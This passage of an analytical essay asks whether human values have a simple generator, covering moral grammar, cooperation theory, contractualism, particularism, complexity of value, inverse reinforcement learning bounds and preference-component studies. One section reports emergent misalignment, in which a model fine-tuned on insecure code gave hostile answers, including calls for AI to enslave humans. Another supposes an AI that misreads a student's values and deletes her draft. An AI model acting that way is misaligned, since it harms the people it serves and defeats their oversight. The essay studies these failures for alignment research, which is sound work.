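People can also judge cases that nobody taught them about, such as those involving looping railway tracks. Most participants who judged Denise and Frank differently could not give a reason that would justify the difference, so they were probably not applying a rule that someone had explained to them. Supporters of moral grammar conclude that part of the system is innate.

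Shaun Nichols and colleagues replied in 2016 that children could learn such rules from only a few examples. Suppose a child is deciding between a narrow rule against causing harm, which covers ten kinds of action, and a broad rule that also forbids letting harm happen, which covers those ten and ten more. She sees adults scold people five times, always for causing harm. If each kind of violation is equally common, the probability of these examples is (1/10)^5 under the narrow rule and (1/20)^5 under the broad one, so they are 32 times as likely under the narrow rule. If she thought the rules equally plausible beforehand, she should now be 97% sure of the narrow one, even though nobody has told her that letting harm happen is allowed.

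The child still needs concepts such as cause and intention, and some reason to consider these two rules rather than thousands of others. She may therefore need to inherit only a way of describing actions, and could learn the prohibitions themselves. Whether the prohibitions are inherited or learned, a few rules could produce judgements about endless new cases.

But these rules would not be the only influence on her answers. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which people read such dilemmas affected their judgements, even among professional philosophers. The order also affected whether the philosophers endorsed the principle of double effect afterwards. Moral judgements are thus open to context effects too, which a grammar with fixed rules does not explain.

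### Seven forms of cooperation

Mikhail's rules describe how people judge harm, but they don't explain why people admire courage or loyalty. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They use game theory to identify these problems, and predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting what others already possess.

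The last of these shows how a problem can lead to a moral rule. Suppose two people want a fruit worth 4 points to either, and the loser of a fight would suffer an injury worth −10 points. If they are evenly matched and both fight, each can expect (4 − 10)/2 = −3 points. If both follow the rule that whoever had the fruit first keeps it, and each is first half the time, they average 2 points. Neither gains by breaking the rule alone. A latecomer who attacks an owner who fights back can expect −3 points instead of 0, and an owner who gives way gets 0 instead of 4.

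Curry and his colleagues searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for judgements about the seven behaviours and found 962. In 961 of these, people regarded the behaviour as good. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and they were about equally common in every region of the world.

The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired those who stole openly from others. Godfrey (2024), in *Universals of Morality (without God)*, quotes Whitehouse's explanation that this kind of theft was a courageous assertion of dominance, so bravery had taken priority over respect for property. That may well be right, but the theory lists seven things people approve of without giving their relative weights, so it could not have predicted that the islanders would admire the thief and not the owner.

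The study is good evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperation, but weaker evidence that morality consists of cooperation, because the researchers looked only for judgements about the seven cooperative behaviours. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people in Brazil and the United States about a family who ate their dog after a car had killed it. Many participants, especially poorer ones, condemned the family even though they thought nobody had been harmed. Their objection does not seem to be about a failure to cooperate.

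Curry and other colleagues proposed in 2022 that the seven elements combine into more complex virtues, as atoms combine into molecules. Seven elements make 127 combinations of one or more, including 21 pairs, and the researchers found an example of each pair. For instance, helping relatives and deferring to superiors combine into filial piety, and fair division and respect for possession combine into queuing.

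A small set of elements can therefore produce a large moral vocabulary, but naming each pair is a fairly easy test. Two of the 21 examples are rules of inheritance. Combining family with fair division gives gavelkind, in which sons inherit equally, and combining it with possession gives primogeniture, in which the eldest inherits everything. A society has to choose between these rules, and the seven elements are compatible with either.

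### What people would agree to

A theory could settle such conflicts by specifying a procedure for weighing people's interests. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, begins with the old philosophical idea that an action is right if rational people would agree to it in a fair negotiation. Negotiating everything would take far too long, so the paper proposes that people use shortcuts, such as fixed rules or a quick estimate of who gains and who loses. This is a moral version of the resource-rational analysis that Lieder and Griffiths apply to biases.

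Queues illustrate the idea. Suppose ten people are waiting in a delicatessen, and each will take two minutes to serve. An eleventh customer wants only a plastic spoon, which takes ten seconds. If he goes straight to the counter, he saves 20 minutes and each of the others loses ten seconds. Anyone who might need a spoon one day has a reason to accept this exception. If he wanted lunch, he would still save 20 minutes, but each of the others would lose two minutes. The gains and losses cancel out, so people have no reason to let him in if they expect to be in every position equally often. Awad, Levine and colleagues have found that people allow some kinds of queue-jumping and not others, so they are not just applying a rule against it.

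The theory also predicts when people will stop relying on a rule. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases, and a person loses *S* points for a wrong answer and 1 point for thinking the case through. Thinking is worthwhile if 0.05 × *S* is more than 1, so *S* must be above 20. *Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction by varying the stakes in two moral dilemmas. With higher stakes, more people abandoned the general rule for a more effortful kind of reasoning. The researchers also gave the dilemmas to large language models and found mixed evidence that the models did the same.

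This experiment supports the idea that moral thinking uses limited effort sensibly, but it doesn't show that the effort goes into imagining an agreement. Someone trying to produce the best total outcome would also think harder when more was at stake. In the queue, the rule people would agree to is also the one that wastes the least time overall. To distinguish the theories, researchers need cases in which people would agree to something other than the best total outcome, or in which someone affected by the outcome could not take part in an agreement.

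Animals cannot negotiate, and neither can people who are not yet born. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that ordinary judgements about both are hard for resource-rational contractualism to explain, and that rival theories can explain more than Levine and her colleagues allow. We could imagine someone bargaining on behalf of a cow, but we would first have to decide how much the cow's interests matter, which is a large part of what the theory should explain.

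People's choice of method may depend on more than how much thinking they can do. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) notes that automatic decisions persist and that people prefer certain kinds of judgement. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and her colleagues accept that the commentaries clarify the theory's limits, and they revise some of their ideas in response.

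Like other resource-rational theories, this one can fit almost any result unless researchers say in advance which shortcut people will use and when. Wu and her colleagues did this for the effect of stakes, but nobody has done it for moral judgement in general.

### Features that change sides

These three theories assume that some features of an action consistently count for or against it. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, denies this. *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism* illustrates his view with two cases. Returning something you borrowed is usually good, but not if the lender turns out to have stolen it. Telling the truth is usually good, but it would be regrettable to help a Gestapo agent willingly, even by telling him the time.

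Dancy thinks honesty may not count at all in favour of telling the agent the time, whereas someone who believes in principles could say that it still counts but is outweighed by other considerations. Philosophers call Dancy's view holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it or no reason at all. A receptive audience can enable the humour to be a reason, offensiveness can cancel that reason, and an unduly sombre mood can strengthen it.

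Holism does not by itself rule out principles. Let *f* be how funny a remark is, and let *a* be 1 if the audience would enjoy a joke, 0 if they wouldn't understand it and −1 if they are grieving and a joke would hurt them. Then

strength of the reason to make the remark = *f* × *a*

In front of grieving people, a funnier remark is a worse one. Humour here counts against a remark instead of for it, as Dancy says it can, but a single multiplication covers all three audiences. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make the same point with Kant, who arguably thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an action only when it is consistent with the moral law. The importance of happiness then depends on the context, and a principle specifies how.

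Dancy answers that if reasons work this way, a principle that fit them all would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were simply being a pleasure without malice, it would be no accident that pleasure counts only when it is free of malice.

Selim Berker raises an objection to particularists who also deny that reasons combine in any finitely expressible way. We normally take "this counts in favour of the action" to mean that it pushes the overall verdict towards the action. If no rule connects the reasons to the verdict, it is unclear what the phrase means, but a rule that did connect them would look like a moral principle.

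Particularists need not go that far. *Moral Particularism*, the Stanford Encyclopedia's shorter entry, suggests that the strongest defensible version allows for some moral principles but denies that good moral judgement depends on them. On this view, principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person doesn't need. This version is compatible with a generator of moral judgements, but looking for that generator among the principles people state would be a mistake.

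### The argument from patterns

John McDowell gave a different reason for doubting that principles could capture moral concepts. In 1981 he argued that if we described all the actions people correctly call cruel without using any moral or evaluative words, the descriptions might have nothing in common that would let us identify further cruel actions. Philosophers call such a concept shapeless. Someone who didn't understand cruelty would see only an assortment of insults, injuries, silences and jokes.

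Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People learn words such as "right" and "cruel" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply the words to new cases and mostly agree with other competent speakers.
3. This would be impossible if the old and new cases had nothing in common that a learner could pick up.
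4. Whether an action is right depends on its non-moral features, so the pattern must exist among those features.

Their own example is a broken promise. We hear that somebody broke a promise and think he did wrong. Then we learn he had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died because he broke it, and we return to our first opinion. Our verdict changes twice, both times in response to non-moral information, and a single rule fits all three stages: keep your promises unless keeping them leads to more deaths than breaking them.

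Some arithmetic shows why the third step is plausible. If 20 yes-or-no questions describe everything relevant about an action, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible actions. If the verdicts on them were independent of one another, half "right" and half "wrong", someone who had learned 1,000 verdicts would still have to guess the rest, and would be correct half the time. If she is correct about 90% of the others, the verdicts cannot be independent.

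McDowell and his defenders resist the fourth step. Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, accepts that we need an account of how people acquire moral concepts from examples, but denies that the similarities between those examples must be ones that only a believer in principles could recognise. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, also offers a limited defence of shapelessness against Jackson and his colleagues. A particularist can say that what cruel actions have in common is their cruelty, and that a learner comes to see it directly. But two actions cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some non-moral way, so the learner must somehow be responding to those non-moral differences.

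Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, separates two claims that McDowell's words could express. On the weaker reading, the meaning of a moral word doesn't include a non-moral description of the cases it covers. This is easy to accept, since people could recognise gold before anyone knew what atoms it was made of. On the stronger reading, no such description unites the cases, even for someone who has investigated them fully. Particularists need the stronger claim, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. He adds that many non-moral words, perhaps including "pain" and "belief", may be equally shapeless, in which case we would learn little about morality in particular from the shapelessness of moral words.

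### Whether a learnable pattern has to be short

Jackson and his colleagues make a good case that there is a pattern, but a pattern that people can learn may still be too long for anyone to state. For example, a simple program could store the 1,000 actions with their verdicts and give each new action the verdict of the stored action that shares the most answers with it. It will do well if similar actions usually deserve the same verdict. Each stored action takes 20 answers and a verdict, so the program stores 21,000 yes-or-no entries. That is about a fiftieth of the full table of 1,048,576 verdicts, which is why the program can handle actions that aren't stored. But the list is still far longer than any moral code, and there may be no way to shorten it without changing some of the program's verdicts.

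A statement of this program's principles would consist of its method for comparing actions and a very long list of examples. Like the learning rule in the swimming example, the method is short but needs a long record of experience. A theory of moral learning could therefore be short even if no short theory of right and wrong exists. The question of how to measure the description length of such a pattern applies to values of every kind.

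Dancy has suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify situations without principles. Marcello Guarini tested the idea in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) by training simple networks to classify moral cases. He asks whether their classifications depend on "surveyable" standards, meaning standards of limited length and complexity, and uses the networks to question Dancy's suggestion. A network with no written rules may still give a few features fairly steady weights, much as a principle would. Researchers can check this by examining the network, but the absence of stated rules doesn't settle it.

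A classifier can also test McDowell's claim, provided that its inputs contain no moral terms. If the descriptions already call an action "cruel" or "fair", the classifier is using the concepts it is supposed to do without. If they mention only who did what and what happened, good performance would count against shapelessness. The test cases must be very different from the training cases, because McDowell could accept that a classifier reproduces people's verdicts on familiar actions and still expect it to fail on unfamiliar ones that someone who understood cruelty would judge correctly.

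Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that the activities we call games, such as chess, football, patience and throwing a ball against a wall, seem to have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Children nevertheless learn the word "game" from a few examples and apply it to games they have never seen. This supports the reply to Jackson and his colleagues, since people can evidently learn a pattern they cannot state.

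The example also poses a difficulty for particularists. In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits proposed that playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she agrees to move it only with a club. The definition covers a surprising range of cases, though it has trouble with children's games of make-believe, which may have no obstacles. People had used the word "game" for centuries without noticing that such a short definition, even if only nearly right, would cover most of its uses. The participants who could not explain why they judged Denise and Frank differently may likewise have been following a principle they had never put into words.

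## How simple human values are, and by which measure

Suits covered most games with one sentence, but the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could do the same for the things people value. Suppose engineers had to write down an AI's goals in advance, and the AI could learn nothing more from people afterwards. According to his complexity-of-value thesis, set out in LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, the engineers would need a large amount of data to make it do the right things, and any simple goal would almost certainly be wrong.

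People who hope to find a simple generator of values seem to disagree with Yudkowsky, but they may mean something different by "simple". A few mechanisms can produce values that take millions of lines to describe, and those values may still differ between people in only a few ways.

### The case for complexity

Natural selection has a single criterion, how well organisms pass on their genes. No organism can pursue this directly, so evolution gave humans many separate drives that used to serve it. Yudkowsky calls these drives "godshatter", because they are pieces of one purpose that people now pursue for their own sake. For example, a couple who enjoy sex and use contraception are not mistaken about their own goals. Evolution's criterion takes only a few words to state, but it doesn't describe what people want.

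Yudkowsky cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Treating freedom as only a means to happiness would shorten the list, but he argues that this works only for an agent with few options. An agent that can only give people slightly more freedom may do so to make them happier. But a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness, without freedom. Anyone who dislikes that outcome values something besides happiness. A committed hedonist could accept it, so the example doesn't disprove hedonism, but it is evidence about what most people value.

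He also argues that we should expect attempts to compress values to fail. There are 256^1000 different strings of 1,000 bytes, but only about 256^990 descriptions of 990 bytes or fewer. Each description can stand for only one string, so at most about one string in 10^24 can be shortened by 10 bytes or more. (The figure on LessWrong is fewer than 1 in 1,024, which is true but greatly understates how rare such strings are.) However, this reasoning applies to strings picked at random. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them. Human values also came from a process, so the counting argument can't show that they have no short description, though it is a reason to be sceptical of anyone who claims to have found one.

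Yudkowsky thinks a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, work for factual questions of every kind. This is why humans, who evolved to answer questions such as where to find fruit, could later work out general relativity. He thinks no such small set of principles covers values. An AI that behaves well on a varied set of moral problems might therefore fail on the next one, much as McDowell would expect a classifier without the concept of cruelty to mislabel new cases of it.

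An AI might still be able to learn values if the thesis is true. Yudkowsky compares defining worthwhile happiness to hand-writing a rule for recognising pictures of cats, which he considers impossible. Neural networks have since become good at recognising cats by learning from labelled pictures.

### How much a missing piece matters

Yudkowsky adds that value is fragile. If a full definition of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. His example is an AI whose definition covers everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to live it.

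Whether this happens depends on how values combine. Suppose 20 things matter equally, each at a level between 0 and 1, and the engineers forget one. The AI raises the other 19 to 1 and leaves the forgotten one at 0, because it can use the resources elsewhere. The result is 95% of the maximum if the total value is the average of the levels, but zero if it is their product.

Consciousness seems to multiply the other values, since a pleasure that nobody feels is worth nothing. A good reputation probably adds to them, because a life without one can still be good. The danger of leaving out a value therefore depends on which kind it is, but engineers who forgot one wouldn't know which kind they had forgotten.

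### Three measures of simplicity

Someone who calls human values simple could be referring to any of these:

- **Number of mechanisms:** how many separate processes produce the values.
- **Description length:** how long the shortest program or text is that reproduces them exactly.
- **Number of dimensions:** how many numbers per person we need to record how her preferences differ from other people's.

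The mechanisms and the description length are connected. If we had a program for the generator and a complete record of someone's experience, we could run one on the other to reproduce her values. Therefore

length of values ≤ length of generator + length of experience + a small constant

where the constant covers the instruction to run the program. The values may be much shorter than this limit, because much of what happens to a person leaves no trace on what she cares about. But a short generator does not make them short.

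The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which takes one of four forms, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Describing an innate generator of values can't take more than that, apart from describing the chemistry that turns genes into a body. Even if only 10 bits a second of what a person saw and heard affected her values, 30 years of being awake 16 hours a day would add nearly 800 megabytes, which is more than the genome holds.

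Byrnes estimates that the innate rewards would take thousands of lines of code to describe, and that everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. He points out that nobody has 5,000 genes for liking 5,000 particular things, such as one river or one neighbour. His line counts are rough guesses, but even the lowest would make the description of adult desires hundreds of times longer than that of the rewards that helped produce them.

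The description length of human values also depends on how much computing power we allow. Yudkowsky imagines a very simple machine that reruns evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species, until it finds one like humanity. Its program would be a short description of human values, but nobody could run it, and running it would be monstrous. He therefore limits his thesis to specifications that developers could acceptably use.

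The number of dimensions can be small when the description is long. Suppose that everyone in a town rates 500 things, and that each person's ratings follow the formula

rating = shared rating + personal score × contrast

The shared ratings and the contrasts are the same for everyone, so people differ only in a single number, their personal score. Preferences in the town therefore vary along one dimension, but the lists of ratings and contrasts take 1,000 numbers to write down. A value that everyone holds equally strongly, such as wanting air to breathe, makes the description longer without adding a dimension.

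A simple mechanism can also produce tastes that vary along many dimensions. If people all learn by the rule in the swimming example, and their luck with each of 500 activities is unrelated to their luck with the others, their tastes will vary along 500 dimensions. So if values are simple by one of these measures, we can infer little about whether they are simple by the others.

### The argument for a bottleneck

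Gunnar Zarncke (2026) argues in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* that the messiness of human values may be good news for value learning. In his view, evolution routed motivation through a few narrow channels in the brain, so small genetic changes could adjust behaviour. An AI might be able to learn such values from what people do, but it would need far too many examples to learn consistent values with a thousand dimensions. He thinks we should expect inconsistencies when a brain compresses information and loses some of it. He is confident in the direction of the argument but not in its numbers.

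Compression alone would not produce the context effects described earlier. Suppose the brain reduced each option to ten numbers and added them up with fixed weights. A person would then be indifferent between options that differed only in ways the ten numbers missed. But each option would still have the same total whatever the alternatives were, so her choices would fit a utility function. A preference reversal requires the numbers or the weights to change with the question, and reducing options to a few numbers doesn't explain why they would.

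One commenter on the post doubted that the genetic bottleneck makes any difference, arguing that any effective learning system has to favour simple solutions, so the brain would do this even without narrow channels.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Zarncke's numbers come from a theorem about learning by watching an expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of *k* known features. For a driver, these might include which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The learner measures how much of each feature the expert collects on average, then looks for a way of behaving that collects about the same amounts. To come within *ε* of the expert's total reward with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough to watch *m* demonstrations, where

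*m* ≥ 2*k* / (*ε*(1 − *γ*))² × ln(2*k* / *δ*)

The number *γ* is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. Setting *γ* to 0.9 makes the learner look about 10 steps ahead, and 0.99 about 100 steps.

Zarncke sets *ε* to 0.1 and *δ* to 0.05. With *γ* = 0.99 and 10 features, the first part of the formula is 20 divided by one millionth, or 20 million, and the logarithm is about 6, so *m* is 120 million. With 1,000 features, *m* is 21.2 billion. With *γ* = 0.9, both figures are a hundred times smaller, at 1.2 million and 212 million. For either value of *γ*, 1,000 features require 177 times as many demonstrations as 10, close to the factor of about 200 that Zarncke reports.

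By the theorem, these numbers of demonstrations are enough, but a learner may need far fewer. Zarncke treats them as the numbers needed, and concludes that "we are doomed" if values are complex. In one of Abbeel and Ng's own experiments, on a grid with 64 features and *γ* = 0.99, the learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. The formula gives about a billion for that case at Zarncke's settings. In a driving simulator with 15 features, the learner imitated each of five driving styles after a single two-minute demonstration.

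Zarncke's tolerance is also stricter than he intends. He describes *ε* = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but in the theorem *ε* is an absolute amount of reward. When *γ* is 0.99, the total reward can be as high as 100, so 0.1 is only 0.1% of the maximum. A 10% tolerance would require *ε* = 10, which would make every figure 10,000 times smaller.

A later theorem further weakens the case for a bottleneck. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire prove a similar guarantee for their own algorithm, without the factor of *k* outside the logarithm. The factor disappears because the two proofs measure error differently. If the estimate of each feature is off by *e*, the straight-line distance between the estimated list and the true one can be as large as *e* × √*k*. Abbeel and Ng's proof has to keep this distance small, so it requires more accurate estimates as the list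 grows. Syed and Schapire's proof uses the error in the total reward, which can't exceed *e* however long the list is, because the weights in the reward add up to at most 1. They believe their analysis of the number of demonstrations also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

The table gives the number of demonstrations that each theorem guarantees to be enough when *γ* is 0.99, leaving out other sources of error:

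| Theorem and tolerance | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Original theorem, *ε* = 0.1 | 120 million | 21.2 billion |
| Original theorem, *ε* = 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Later theorem, *ε* = 0.1 | 108 million | 191 million |
| Later theorem, *ε* = 10 | 11,000 | 19,000 |

Under the later theorem, a hundred times as many features require only 1.8 times as many demonstrations. The number of dimensions therefore matters much less than Zarncke supposes, at least in this setting.

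Both theorems also assume that the learner already knows the features, which is a far more serious limitation for human values. A learner that can recognise friendship, freedom and fairness in any situation already has most of the description and only has to find the weights. With a single feature, "how good this is", the learner would need very few demonstrations, but all the difficulty would lie in defining that feature. As Abbeel and Ng say, their algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward, because it only has to perform about as well as the expert.

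### Counting the components of preference

Zarncke also cites evidence that a few dimensions capture most of the variation in preferences. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one of his sources, used 550,000 comparisons in which a person or an AI model had preferred one chatbot response to another. A language model turned each response into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the researchers subtracted the rejected response's list from the preferred one's. They then applied principal components analysis to these differences, the method used earlier to reduce 21 economic behaviours to six components.

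The first component alone predicted preferences on a standard test about as well as a model trained to predict them (73.5% against 73.3%). Others were better at judging particular qualities, and one chose the funnier response 96% of the time. When the researchers combined components to suit a new purpose, the results stopped improving after about 100 of the 2,048, and most of the best components were among the first 40. Luo and colleagues do not report how much of the variation these components explain.

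But the components describe the responses more than the people. Principal components analysis uses products of pairs of numbers, which stay the same if both numbers change sign, so it would have found the same components if everyone had preferred the opposite response in every comparison. People's preferences come in mainly when the researchers choose which way each component points and how much weight it gets. Even randomly chosen directions did well at that stage. With five examples of each quality to learn from, a mixture of random directions reached 85% accuracy, compared with 90% for a mixture of 100 components and 71% for a single trained model.

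Keeping track of who made each choice gives a better count of the dimensions along which people differ. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) does this with two large international collections of opinions about chatbot responses. Its model gives everyone a shared direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions and adds a personal adjustment for each user. On one of the collections, the shared direction raised accuracy from 64% to 67%. Removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the adjustments were no more useful for people with over 200 comparisons each.

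The method can find personal tastes when they are strong enough. In one test on invented users with opposing tastes, each user's own direction predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a shared direction. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed weaker differences, or ones that the model represents in another way. Even the most accurate predictions for real users were wrong for a third of choices. Preferences between chatbot responses also reveal little about people's religion or what they want for their children.

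Other studies find more dimensions. *Who Owns That?* (2026), which compares people's judgements about ownership with those of language models, needs 18 components to explain 80% of the variation among 108 sets of human answers, but only 14 for the models. Ownership is a small part of what people care about, so 18 components are hard to reconcile with a commenter's suggestion on Zarncke's post that fewer than ten would explain most of the variation in how good we think actions are. But the count also depends on which questions the researchers ask and whether they stop at 70%, 80% or 95% of the variation.

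Zarncke proposes a more direct test: asking people many questions about their values and seeing when further answers stop improving predictions. He expects this to happen after about 150 comparisons if there are about ten dimensions. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that a model trained only on one user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance. But that model had to learn from a single person without knowing which features matter to people in general, so it may have needed more comparisons than the number of dimensions alone would require.

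### One direction inside a language model

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including calls for AI to enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. Researchers call this spread from one narrow fault to many others "emergent misalignment".

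Another commenter on Zarncke's post sees this as evidence that values have few dimensions. Later studies often found that one or a few directions in a model's internal activity controlled the whole range of bad behaviour, from flawed code to false medical advice. If changing that activity along a single direction can make a model worse in so many ways, the model may represent morality in very few dimensions.

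A reply in the same discussion distinguishes a concept from the direction that represents it. A language model probably also has one direction, or very few, for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number. The number is meaningful only to a system that already has concepts of trunks, tusks and herds. Similarly, the direction for goodness indicates how good something is by standards already stored in the model's weights. This reply seems right, because emergent misalignment shows that a model connects many kinds of bad behaviour, but not that a short text could explain to an outsider what they have in common.

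The direction may represent a type of character as much as a moral concept. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded the internal activity of three language models as they played several hundred roles. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation between roles. In ordinary conversations, however, these components explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity. The researchers could compare versions from before and after assistant training for only one model. The components were nearly identical in both versions, so the model had probably learned them from its original training text. A small change could then make a model act like a villain because that text already included thousands of villains.

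Zarncke's other source has a similar limitation. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied internal activity from an instruction-trained language model into the version from before that training. He measured how far this moved the older version towards the responses people preferred. Copying four components of the activity in one layer had nearly the full effect. Chaudhury writes that these four contain about 15% of the variance, but his table lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986. If that ratio is the share of variance, the four components contain almost all of it, so their large effect is unsurprising. The experiment used one small model and 80 comparisons, and it measured how training had changed the model, not how many things people value.

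Language models suggest an upper limit on description length. As the commenter who cited emergent misalignment points out, a model with 8 billion parameters fits into 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, with room for a decent approximation of goodness alongside everything else it encodes. Byrnes's lower guess of millions of lines would fit easily, at about 40 megabytes per million lines of 40 characters, but a billion lines would take 40 gigabytes. However, his guess covered everything one adult likes, including her own neighbours and the river near her home, and a model that encodes only what people in general care about would lack those personal details.

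## Inferring values from behaviour when the biases are unknown

A learner that copies a driver well will also copy her bad habits. To help people do better than they would alone, an AI has to work out what they are trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by using a person's behaviour to infer her reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome.

A person's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how she decides, but an observer sees only the behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. But an AI that attributed her behaviour to a bias towards short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys long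 nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

Researchers usually assume that people choose the best option apart from random errors. The probability of each action is then proportional to

e^(*α* × expected reward)

where *α* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If *α* is 1 and one of two options is worth a point more, she picks it 73% of the time. The formula allows for occasional slips but not for repeated mistakes in the same direction. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. According to the formula, she wants to smoke.

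### Five explanations of one lunch

Evans and colleagues also describe Alice, who walks towards a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. A natural guess is that she preferred the café but gave in to temptation. For example, suppose the café is worth 10 points to her and the doughnut 6, and that she divides each value by 1 plus the number of minutes she has to wait for it.

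When she sets out, the shop is two minutes away and the café three. The doughnut counts for 6/3 = 2 and the café for 10/4 = 2.5, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for 6 and the café, still a minute away, for 10/2 = 5, so she goes in. Economists call this way of weighing the future hyperbolic discounting.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that such an explanation always has rivals that fit equally well. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever method turns her wants into actions. Alice's lunch fits at least five combinations:

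| Explanation | What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted | Café 10, doughnut 6 | Divides by 1 plus the wait, takes the larger result |
| Rational | 1 for each thing she does, 0 for the alternative | Takes the larger |
| Perverse | −1 for each thing she does, 0 for the alternative | Takes the smaller |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Heads for the café and then enters the shop, whatever the rewards |
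| Tempted in reverse | Café −10, doughnut −6 | Divides by 1 plus the wait, takes the smaller result |

These explanations predict the same behaviour but call for different kinds of help. If Alice is tempted, an AI could suggest a route that avoids the shop. If she is rational, it should leave her alone. If she is tempted in reverse, it should keep her away from both places, especially the café.

Any reward function will fit a person's observed behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data doesn't help. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling all of Alice's rewards would not change which actions are best for her, and if we knew she was rational, we could learn more about her rewards by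 watching her in new surroundings.

An AI that doesn't know what someone wants can't avoid the risk of serving them badly either. Suppose it must choose between two options, each worth between −1 and 1 to that person. If it picks one, it may fall 2 points short of the best choice, the largest shortfall possible. If it tosses a coin, it may still fall 1 point short on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that any policy risks at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

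The same ambiguity makes manipulation hard to detect. When a misleading advertisement persuades people to buy a product, a naive AI may infer that they like the product. But their purchases are equally consistent with the advertisement interfering with their decisions without changing what they want.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length and argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not lead to the intended one.

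Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person would do is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour must together be at least about that long, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. The indifferent explanation consists of the million-bit program and a short instruction to ignore rewards, so its length is close to the minimum. The rational explanation uses the same program to give a point for whatever she does, and the perverse explanation uses it to deduct one, so they are also close to the minimum.

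The intended explanation can't be much shorter than these, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer. It has to record how irrational the person is in each situation, which cannot be determined from her behaviour alone. They point out that Americans and Indians explain the same actions differently, and that people disagree about which answer to the Allais paradox is rational. Some people change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

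The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it. An instruction to take the smaller result is as short as an instruction to take the larger one, so "tempted in reverse" is about as simple as "tempted". Simplicity alone therefore gives no good reason to favour what Alice wants over its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting the programs' running time as well as their length doesn't solve the problem.

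This limits what a simple generator could contribute. If a short program turned Alice's experience into her choices, it would shorten all five explanations by about the same amount. We could not tell from the program which of its parts represent wants and which represent mistakes.

### Assumptions that would narrow the choice

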